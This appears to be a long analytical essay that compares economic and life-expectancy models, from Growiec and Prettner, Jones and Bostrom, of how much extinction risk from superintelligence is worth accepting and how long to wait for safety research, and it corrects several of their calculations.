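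Suppose that 1 percentage point of the 3 percent discount rate represents this ordinary mortality. If AI halved it, the rate would fall to 2.5 percent after a successful launch. The effect on the baseline limit is:

| Change to Growiec and Prettner's baseline | Tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28% |
| A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | 16% |
| AI halves ordinary mortality | 17% |
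| Both | 30% |

So someone who accepts the $20 million year of life but expects AI to halve mortality would still tolerate a 17 percent risk.

Two other assumptions have smaller effects. Growiec and Prettner expect that AI under human control would also speed up growth, but they use 1.75 percent for every future without a takeover. If controlled AI could deliver 5 percent, a takeover would add less to growth, and the tolerable risk of takeover would fall to 0.17 percent at θ = 1.5 and 40 percent under log utility. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work of this kind assumes misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. If half of misaligned AIs killed everyone and the rest did no harm, the tolerable probability of misalignment would double to 0.56 percent, while the tolerable probability of extinction would stay the same.

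### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner next suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year forever to make a good outcome certain. They report this only for log utility, the case where the planner cares least about extinction. At higher curvature, the planner would give up almost all consumption.

With the baseline growth and discount rates, a good future is worth 692 units of welfare, so a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction lowers expected welfare by 69 units. Under log utility, cutting consumption to a fraction f in every year lowers welfare by −ln(f)/0.03. Setting this equal to 69 gives f = 0.125, so the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk. This is less drastic than it looks, because consumption grows by 30 percent a year and would return to today's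 level in about seven years. To avoid certain extinction in 100 years, the planner would give up as much as 92 percent.

Growiec and Prettner say the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year even with very low estimates of the risk. For this case they set p₃ and p₄ at 1 percent each, and with baseline growth and discounting the payment is 25 percent. They connect the case with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. But the combined risk of about 2 percent applies once the AI has taken over, and their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover a probability of only half a percent. If the planner allows for that, the payment falls from 25 to about 0.14 percent of consumption.

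For the United States this is still about $27 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Their conclusion that society spends far too little therefore still holds after the correction, provided that the money would remove the risk, as their calculation assumes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The paradox of doom*, suggest why people might spend too little on reducing extinction risk. The risk makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. In their takeover model, a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Adding a 2 percent yearly risk to the 3 percent discount rate lowers the share of consumption the planner would give up to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. That share falls from 92 to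 27 percent.

### How much safety the money buys

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger arrives over the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

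The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much risk the money removes. In a March 2025 draft, Jones assumes that after spending x, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In the baseline, the risk without spending, δ₀, is 1 percent, and φ is one half, so spending can remove at most half of the risk. He sets α so that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, which lowers the total from 1 to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent.

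The danger arrives once, after ten years, and the planner chooses what share of GDP to spend each year until then to reduce the risk. In the baseline, the best share is 15.8 percent, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones picked these values as plausible and did not estimate them from data. To allow for the uncertainty, he ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, and it averaged 8.1 percent. When the planner also valued a future generation as large as the present population, the best share was at least 1 percent of GDP in 84 percent of the runs.

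The baseline result fails a simple check. At Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the planner pays four times what the safety is worth. The draft's equations appear to include the safety bought by ten years of spending but only one year's lost consumption. Counting only one year's loss reproduces the 15.8 percent. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best share in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Jones keeps the same equations and results in the August 2025 slides on the same work.

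With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. A 5 percent risk is in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But spending would still be worthwhile in only about one in six of his simulations, mainly because none of them has an initial risk above 2 percent.

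His assumption about effectiveness has a separate weakness. It describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP on safety, about $28 trillion for the United States, and nobody has evidence about spending on that scale. It also treats the first dollar as the most productive. If safety research achieved little until it solved some central problem, the best budget might be either very large or zero.

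In the slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, to reduce the risk is easy to justify. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to Americans alone, so the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for instance from 1 to 0.997 percent. His baseline values imply a reduction of about 0.0012 points, so $100 billion would be justified only if safety research were two or three times as effective as he assumes, or the initial risk were two or three times as high.

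### Reducing a risk that is already acceptable

A planner who accepts a risk can still want it lower. In the first section's example, with success worth 100, catastrophe worth 0 and never building worth 60, the break-even probability is 40 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, launching is worth 80, so the planner should go ahead if the only choices are to launch or never build. Safety work that cut the risk to 10 percent would raise the value of launching to 90, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as 10 in value to do that work first.

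When the risk is above the break-even probability, a small reduction may be worth nothing. If the risk fell from 60 to 50 percent, the planner would still refuse to launch, because launching would be worth 50 and not launching is worth 60. If it fell from 60 to 30 percent, the planner would launch and the value would rise from 60 to 70. If a rival were going to launch regardless, each percentage point cut from the rival's risk would be worth the same, however high the risk was at the start.

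Growiec and Prettner's planner with log utility would launch superintelligence at any risk of immediate extinction up to 45 percent, but would also give up seven-eighths of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk. Similarly, a 1 percent risk is well below Jones's 4.9 percent cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, but removing it would still be worth $100,000 to each person.

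## Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation for people now alive

In Jones's models, longer lives raised the break-even probability far more than extra income did. A simpler calculation leaves out income and future generations. It compares only the years that people now alive can expect to live with and without superintelligence. Without it, nearly all of them will die within a century, most from age or disease.

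### The argument before Bostrom's paper

In 2025 the argument came up in the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a LessWrong post urging people to say openly what they believe about the dangers of AI. One commenter asked why it mattered so much that extinction is worse than eight billion deaths, since eight billion deaths alone would seem to outweigh the lives that AI medicine might save. Another commenter, habryka, thought this was far from obvious. He argued that someone who gives no weight to future people should try above all to keep the present generation alive, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most tasks, was probably the best way to do that. If AGI took more than fifty years to build, most people now alive would have died of old age first. On this view, rushing would have been better if the risk of extinction was below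 about 50 percent.

Habryka was working out the consequences of a view he rejects. He thinks it is unreasonable to ignore future people, and he puts the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone well above 50 percent.

He took his death rates from a table ChatGPT had produced, in which 8 percent of people now alive die within ten years, 25 percent within twenty and 49 percent within thirty. He concluded that someone with this view should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction if success added more than about 35 years to people's lives. The ten-year figure fits current death rates, but the thirty-year figure is too high. It implies about 4 billion deaths, or 133 million a year, while about 62 million people a year die now. Annual deaths will rise as populations age, but they are unlikely to average more than twice today's number. People now alive therefore have more years to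 lose than the table implies, and success would have to add more than 35 years to justify a 50 percent chance of extinction.

Habryka also objected to a rule he attributed to people with this view, that society should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. He argued that a society following the rule consistently would probably be extinct within a century. The arithmetic is right, since a 1 percent annual risk compounds to about 63 percent over a hundred years. But another participant replied that the choice would not keep recurring, because once AI had made lives very long, people would have no reason to take further risks of this kind.

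A third participant suggested funding longevity research directly. He estimated that the AI industry spends around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research gets far less than $10 billion. Habryka guessed that AI would still do better, because humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither offered evidence, although the baseline depends on who is right.

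Unlike habryka, Matthew Barnett defends giving priority to people now alive in his January 2026 post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He thinks the benefits to billions of them, such as faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products, largely justify speeding AI up. When critics ask why he doesn't judge AI by its effects over billions of years, he answers that people almost never ask this in debates about anything else.

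### Surgery and Russian roulette

By mid-February 2026, Bostrom had published a life-expectancy calculation for people now alive. He was replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

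Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. Whether the patient should have the operation depends on their attitude to risk, how much they discount later years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

Russian roulette offers survivors nothing, so no risk is worth taking. But someone with 40 years left would gain life expectancy by accepting the same 17 percent risk, one bullet in six chambers, if survivors could expect more than 48 more years. Neither Russian roulette nor the heart patient's choice fits the launch of superintelligence in every respect. The heart patient decides only for himself, and if he dies everyone else lives on.

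### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

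The break-even risk comes from the usual formula, 1 − W/S, with W = 40 years and S = 1,400 years. At a 97.1 percent risk of catastrophe, people have a 2.9 percent chance of living 1,400 years, which gives an average of about 40 years.

He then writes the same result with mortality hazards, because a constant hazard of m a year gives a life expectancy of 1/m. The hazard is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent, before the launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent, after a success. He also lets a year of life have a different quality in each case, q₀ before and q₁ after. The baseline is then worth q₀/m₀ and success q₁/m₁, so launching is better when

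x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

His cutoffs for two lengths of life after success are:

| Quality of a year after success | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 60-year column is for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to reverse. The cutoff depends only on the ratio between the two life expectancies, so most of its increase comes from the first few doublings. The cutoff is 50 percent for a life expectancy of 80 years, 80 percent for 200 years and 90 percent for 400 years.

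When success adds only 20 years, the cutoff depends heavily on quality of life. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite wealth could raise the value of a year by at most a sixth, from 6 to 7. With 60 years of life, that would lift the cutoff from 33 to 43 percent. Reaching 67 or 93 percent would require improvements that extra wealth in Jones's model cannot provide, such as freedom from pain, illness and the frailty of old age.

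The formula also assumes that failure kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not, and suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100 percent. This holds only if the survivors get much longer lives. If a misaligned AI instead killed half of humanity and left the rest with their usual 40 remaining years, the highest tolerable probability would be 1,360/1,380, or 98.6 percent.

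Failure could also be worse than death. A commenter under Bostrom's LessWrong post worried about inescapable servitude, perhaps under people who had aligned the AI to themselves. If catastrophe meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, C would be −1,400, and the break-even probability would drop to 1,360/2,800, or 49 percent.

### Discounting later years

Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, so the result changes sharply if people care less about distant years than near ones. With a discount rate ρ, a year of life every year with hazard m is worth 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. If quality stays the same, the break-even probability becomes

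1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

This is the calculation behind the 25 percent that halved mortality alone justifies in Jones's launch model. Bostrom uses rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent and calls them low, medium and high. He publishes the best launch dates for these rates but not the go/no-go cutoffs, which follow from putting his numbers into the formula:

| Discount rate | 1,400 years, same quality | 1,400 years, twice as good | 60 years, same quality |
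|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 11% |

At a 3 percent discount rate, 40 expected years are worth 18.2 years of present life and 1,400 expected years are worth 32.6. Even immortality would be worth only 33.3, raising the cutoff from 44 to 45 percent. So with any substantial discounting, it hardly matters whether people would live 1,400 years or a million.

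Bostrom's published tables of launch dates can be used to check the formula. Each has a row in which safety never improves, so waiting has no benefit and the only choices are to launch now or never. He gives results for risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. Without discounting, the best choice changes from launching to never launching between 95 and 99 percent. It changes between 50 and 80 percent at a 1.5 percent discount rate, and between 20 and 50 percent at rates of 3 and 5 percent. All four results agree with the formula. The closest test is the case with a 1.5 percent discount rate and years that are twice as good. The formula gives a cutoff of 80.4 percent, and in Bostrom's table launching is still the better choice at 80 percent.

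People disagree about how much they should discount their own later years. Bostrom's rate covers only pure impatience. Observed interest rates overstate that impatience because they also reflect people's expectation that they will be richer later. At 3 percent, a 30-year-old would count a year at age 70 as worth less than a third of the present one. Many people would probably choose a lower rate on reflection, so the 61 percent in the table is at least as defensible as the 44 percent.

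The assumption of a constant hazard also affects the result once future years are discounted. At a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people die late in life, so they are more likely to survive the next few decades than the formula implies, and they have more to lose from a catastrophe. If remaining lifetimes were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the average would still be 40 and the undiscounted cutoff would still be 97 percent, but the cutoff at a 3 percent discount rate would fall from 44 to 36 percent.

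### Curvature over years of life

The calculations so far treat a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. They would value ten more years more highly if they had 30 years left than if they had 1,390. He models this with a curvature γ over discounted, quality-adjusted years of life:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The break-even probability is then 1 − (W/S)^(1−γ). Studies in health economics usually find values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26 as his medium value. At that value, a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life. His γ applies to years of life rather than consumption, so it doesn't conflict with the γ of 2 that Jones uses.

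Bostrom's coin flip for double one's remaining years, which he thinks few people would take, is a test of any value of γ. At γ = 0.26 a person would refuse, because heads would have to multiply their remaining years by about 2.55 to make the flip worthwhile. But the same person would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and that also seems too high for most people. Someone who would accept at most 10 percent has a curvature of about 0.85. The cutoffs for the different values are:

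| Curvature over life-years | Doubling one's remaining years | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.26 (Bostrom's medium) | 40% | 93% | 35% | 26% |
| 0.35 (Bostrom's high) | 36% | 90% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 41% | 8% | 6% |

Within Bostrom's range, curvature changes the results much less than discounting does. A curvature of 0.85 changes them a great deal, and someone who also discounts at 3 percent would refuse a one-in-ten risk of extinction even for 1,400 years of life. The 0.26 estimate comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody has data on how people value centuries of extra life. People may refuse the coin flip partly because they imagine being frail in the extra years, or because they have children to raise. They might feel differently about centuries of youth shared with their families.

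At a curvature of 1 or more, this utility function makes immediate death infinitely bad, and the break-even probability falls to zero. Bostrom also tries an exponential function, which caps the value of a life, and sets it to match the medium case for discounted lives. Without discounting, it would limit the break-even probability for someone with 40 years left to 85 percent, however long they could live after superintelligence.

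An extreme version holds that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add almost nothing. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful superintelligence could remove. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

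The study is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would want a thousand more years. The view would also change the result a lot. Suppose that without superintelligence, a 30-year-old would on average live 36 of the 40 years before turning seventy. With the low hazard Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, the average would be 39.4 years, and the break-even probability would be about 9 percent.

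### Where 1,400 years comes from

The 1,400 years is the life expectancy of people who never age past their early twenties. According to Bostrom, healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries have a yearly risk of death between 0.05 and 0.08 percent, mostly from external causes. At 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. At 0.08 and 0.05 percent, it is 1,250 and 2,000 years, and the break-even probabilities of catastrophe are 96.8 and 98 percent.

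Bostrom calls the life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. But a 0.1 percent yearly chance that everyone dies in some other catastrophe would cut it to about 580 years. The cutoff would still be about 93 percent.

When a commenter objected that the number seemed arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". Some opponents of AI had claimed or implied that launching superintelligence would shorten people's life expectancy, and he wanted to show that a launch could lengthen life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe was high.

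The more important uncertainty is whether medicine can stop ageing at all. A superintelligence that cured every present disease without affecting ageing might add only a few decades, as in the 60-year case. If 1,400 years and 60 years are equally likely, success gives 730 years on average and the cutoff is 94.5 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate the cutoff is 33 percent, about midway between 44 percent for the 1,400-year case and 15 percent for the 60-year case.

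### Whether everyone would get the longer life in time

In the go/no-go calculation, everyone's risk of death drops on the day of a successful launch. Yet Bostrom does not expect systems just short of AGI to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then need more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence would presumably shorten the research, but people would still have to produce the treatments and deliver them to eight billion patients.

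Without discounting, a delay in the treatments lowers the cutoff only slightly. If the launch succeeds and the treatments arrive ten years later, with death rates unchanged in the meantime, the cutoff falls from 97.1 to 96.4 percent. A twenty-year delay lowers it to 95.4 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, a ten-year delay lowers the cutoff from 44 to 31 percent, and a twenty-year delay lowers it to 21 percent.

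Unequal access could matter more. One commenter under Bostrom's post questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life, citing obstacles such as exclusive access for elites, national exclusion and slow diffusion. In the commenter's example, only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years, which raises average life expectancy by about four hours and gives a break-even probability of about 0.001 percent.

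If 10 percent of people got the treatment and the rest lived as long as they do now, the undiscounted break-even probability would still be 77 percent, because even a tenth of 1,400 years adds far more than a present lifetime to the average. At a 3 percent discount rate, it would be 7 percent. Both figures are averages that include people who would face the danger and gain no extra life. For someone sure of being left out who expected no other benefit, the break-even probability would be zero.

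Treatments often become cheaper after the rich have paid for the first versions, and an economy run by superintelligence could probably afford to treat everyone. Whether its owners or governments would do so is a political question, and the go/no-go formula assumes they would.

### Whether 40 years is the right baseline

Bostrom gets 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding down. This is probably too low, because deaths in infancy and childhood reduce life expectancy at birth, and a 30-year-old is past those ages. With 50 years instead of 40 and no discounting, the main cutoff falls only from 97.1 to 96.4 percent, and the cutoff for a 20-year gain falls from 33 to 29 percent.

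The average also hides large differences between people. Without discounting, the cutoff is 99.6 percent for someone with five years left and 95.7 percent for someone with sixty. At a 3 percent discount rate and with the 1,400-year life expectancy, the cutoff is 86 percent for someone who would otherwise live exactly five more years, 28 percent for exactly forty and 15 percent for exactly sixty. One critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's argument suits a person over sixty with cancer better than it suits everyone now alive. The criticism has some force for people who discount their later years.

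Ordinary medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a much later launch attractive, and thinks them more plausible if AGI is several decades away. But he gives no probability for them, and the same critic argued that the main calculation should include one. If ordinary research has a 25 percent chance of producing the same treatments in thirty years, and people who live until then get 1,400 more years, the baseline rises from 40 to about 200 years and the undiscounted cutoff drops from 97 to 86 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the cutoff drops only from 44 to 42 percent because the benefits are so far away.

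If medicine on its own could give everyone 1,400 years of life, launching superintelligence would not lengthen lives, and any case for accepting the risk would depend on a better quality of life. If superintelligence made each year twice as good and future years were not discounted, the break-even probability of catastrophe would be 50 percent.

Other commenters asked about cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. A 5 percent chance of revival into a 1,400-year life would add 70 years to the life expectancy of someone who signed up, raising their baseline to 110 years and lowering their undiscounted cutoff to 92 percent. If only superintelligence could revive them, someone would still have to build it eventually, but the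 70 years would be a reason to wait until it was safer.

Combining these corrections reduces the break-even probability from 97 to about 14 percent if people discount at 3 percent, have Bostrom's medium curvature, and wait ten years for treatments that then reach only half of them. None of these assumptions is extreme on its own. If life after success were also twice as good for everyone from the first day, the break-even probability would rise to about 48 percent.

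### What Bostrom claims for the 97 percent

A critic on LessWrong took the go/no-go model to imply that people should accept a 97 percent risk. Bostrom replied that the model "is not meant to show" that such a risk is acceptable, and that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading. He said the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out curvature and the distribution of gains and losses, so he goes on to more complicated models, including some in which people can wait for AI to become safer.

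Bostrom's own wording makes this confusion easy. He captions the table containing the 97.1 percent figure "Acceptable AI-risk" and writes in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". In the working paper he also writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon. The same sentence in the LessWrong version has "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend because nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing or how many people would benefit.

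Bostrom also told commenters that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and so worth working out on its own. Someone who cared even slightly about future generations would count extinction as a greater loss than his calculation does.

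## How the option to wait lowers the break-even figure

The 97 percent figure compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Anyone who could launch it today could usually also launch it in five or ten years, after more work on safety. The baseline W is then the value of the best later launch, which could be hundreds of years of life expectancy instead of 40. A higher W lowers the break-even probability.

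In the first section's example, a ten-year wait lowered the break-even probability from 40 to 14.5 percent, but that result depends on an assumed level of safety for the later launch. Bostrom's timing model calculates the effect of waiting from the speed of safety research and the number of people who die in the meantime.

### Deriving the launch-now threshold

Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion every year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, it is 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. In continuous form, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is today's risk and r is the rate of decline. The value of r is 0.01 for a fall of 1 percent a year, 0.105 for 10 percent, and 0.69 for 50 percent.

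Until the launch, people die at the hazard m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the hazard is m₁ = 1/1,400. Life expectancy with a launch at time t is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

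The best date is the point where a little more waiting stops paying. Suppose the current risk is p and everyone waits one more year. Measured as shares of a 1,400-year life, safety work adds rp by reducing the risk, and the extra year of ordinary life adds 1/1,400, or m₁. Against that, ordinary causes kill a fraction m₀ of people, each of whom had a 1 − p chance of the long life. The gains and the loss are equal when

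rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is the launch-now threshold. If today's risk is at or below it, launching at once gives the highest life expectancy. Otherwise, people do best to wait until the risk has fallen to the threshold. The threshold equals the earlier break-even probability, 97.1 percent, multiplied by m₀/(m₀ + r), so it is lower the faster safety improves. If safety never improves, r is zero and the threshold is 97.1 percent.

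Bostrom's tables give the best waiting times for each starting risk, and his formula gives the thresholds behind them:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch-now threshold | Best wait if today's risk is 50% | Best wait if today's risk is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
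| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only slightly, while if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The table gives 31.4 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but Bostrom prints 14.3, the same number as in the neighbouring cell for an 80 percent risk. His formula gives 14.3 for the 80 percent risk and 31.4 for the 95 percent risk, and a LessWrong commenter who recoded the model reported the same error. For someone facing the 95 percent risk, launching after 14 years instead of 31 would reduce life expectancy by about 32 years.

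### A 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year

With these numbers the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The risk has to fall from 50 to 18.6 percent, which takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years.

If superintelligence is never launched, people can expect to live another 40 years. Launching today gives them a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years, or 700 on average. If they wait 9.4 years, 21 percent of them die first, but the survivors have an 81 percent chance of the 1,400 years, and average life expectancy is about 910 years. Launching today is therefore much better than never launching, but it gives people about 210 fewer years on average than waiting.

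The exact launch date matters much less than the decision to wait. Launching after 5 or 15 years would give a life expectancy of about 875 years, only 4 percent less than launching on the best date would. Waiting gains very little when the risk is just above the threshold. At a risk of 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

The planned launch date doesn't keep moving later as people wait. After three years the risk is 36 percent, and the same calculation then gives a recommended wait of another 6.4 years.

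### The thresholds in other versions of the calculation

The threshold has the same form if people discount later years or expect a better life after a successful launch. Take the break-even probability against never launching, and multiply it by (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. The economists' models have no such simple formula, because income keeps growing during the wait, but the same comparison between launching now and waiting slightly longer gives a threshold for them too. With a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the results are:

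| Calculation | Break-even against never launching | Launch-now threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 19% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 44% | 15% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 25% |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth, mortality halved | 29% | 5% |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth only | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.08% |

The option to wait cuts every figure by about two-thirds or more. Bostrom's undiscounted figure falls the most in percentage points, so it is much closer to Jones's figures here than in the comparison with never launching.

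With the option to wait, discounting can raise or lower the threshold. When a year of life after success is only as good as a year now, discounting lowers the threshold because most of the gain lies centuries ahead. When life after success is twice as good, discounting raises the threshold from 19 to 25 percent because, as Bostrom explains, an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

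A better life after success can raise the threshold only so far. Even if that life were infinitely good, the undiscounted threshold would be only 19.2 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for a life of the same quality as now. People who place a very high value on life after success also want the best chance of reaching it, and above the threshold waiting raises that chance. But if the only alternative were never to launch, an infinitely good life after success would justify any risk short of certain death.

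Age matters far more once people can wait. Without discounting, someone with a life expectancy of 5 years and someone with 60 have almost the same break-even probability when the alternative is never launching. If they can wait and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first person should want to launch now at any risk below 65 percent, and the second only below 13 percent. At a current risk of 30 percent, the first should want an immediate launch and the second should want to wait about eight years.

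### How many people die during the wait

The cost of waiting depends on how many people die in the next few years, which Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5 percent overstates. The actual death rate is about 0.75 percent a year. The derivation above still works if m₀ is the hazard that people face now, and that gives lower thresholds:

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold at a hazard of 2.5% | Threshold at today's death rate |
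|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the constant 2.5 percent death rate isn't too high for every later year. A fairer test spreads remaining lifetimes evenly between 0 and 80 years, as in the previous section. In the worked case, the launch-now threshold is then 10 percent, and the best wait is 13.6 years instead of 9.4, with a 12 percent risk at launch.

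### Faster progress once the system exists

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how AGI will work. Once they have AGI, they can run it in restricted settings, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

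Bostrom's multiphase model quantifies this, assuming 3 percent discounting and a life twice as good after success. The thresholds in the last column follow from the formula above. They omit the curvature over life-years that he includes, and adding it would lower them somewhat.

| Period after AGI becomes available | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch-now threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 3% |
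| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 12% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 37% or 25% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | 53% |

Over the first 1.3 years the risk falls by almost half, while about 3 percent of people die of ordinary causes. When that period ends, the risk threshold for launching rises sharply. Suppose AGI is available today with a 50 percent risk, and progress in period 2c is 5 percent a year. After one year the risk is about 28 percent, and the planner keeps waiting. Four months later it is 26 percent, and the planner launches because another year of waiting would now reduce the risk by much less.

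This is why many of the best waits in Bostrom's tables are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the ends of the first three periods. If the initial risk in the same scenario is 80 percent, the planner waits 6.3 years and launches when the risk is about 32 percent, so the short waits in the model don't imply a low risk at launch.

In Bostrom's model, it is better to wait after the system is built than before, because a year with the finished system removes more risk than a year without it. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until it arrives, but the planner can shorten the ten years. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best choice is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch is then 26 percent, compared with 16 percent after ten years of preparation and the same pause. The planner accepts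 the higher risk out of impatience, and because an earlier launch means fewer ordinary deaths in the meantime and a better life sooner. The result also depends on the windfall being just as large with ten years less research, and Bostrom has no evidence for that.

Waiting can also give researchers time to learn how dangerous the system is. In another version, the planner initially considers risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, after about ten weeks, the average risk has dropped to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24 percent and a fail raises it to 64 percent, so a single test can change the estimate more than all the safety work before it.

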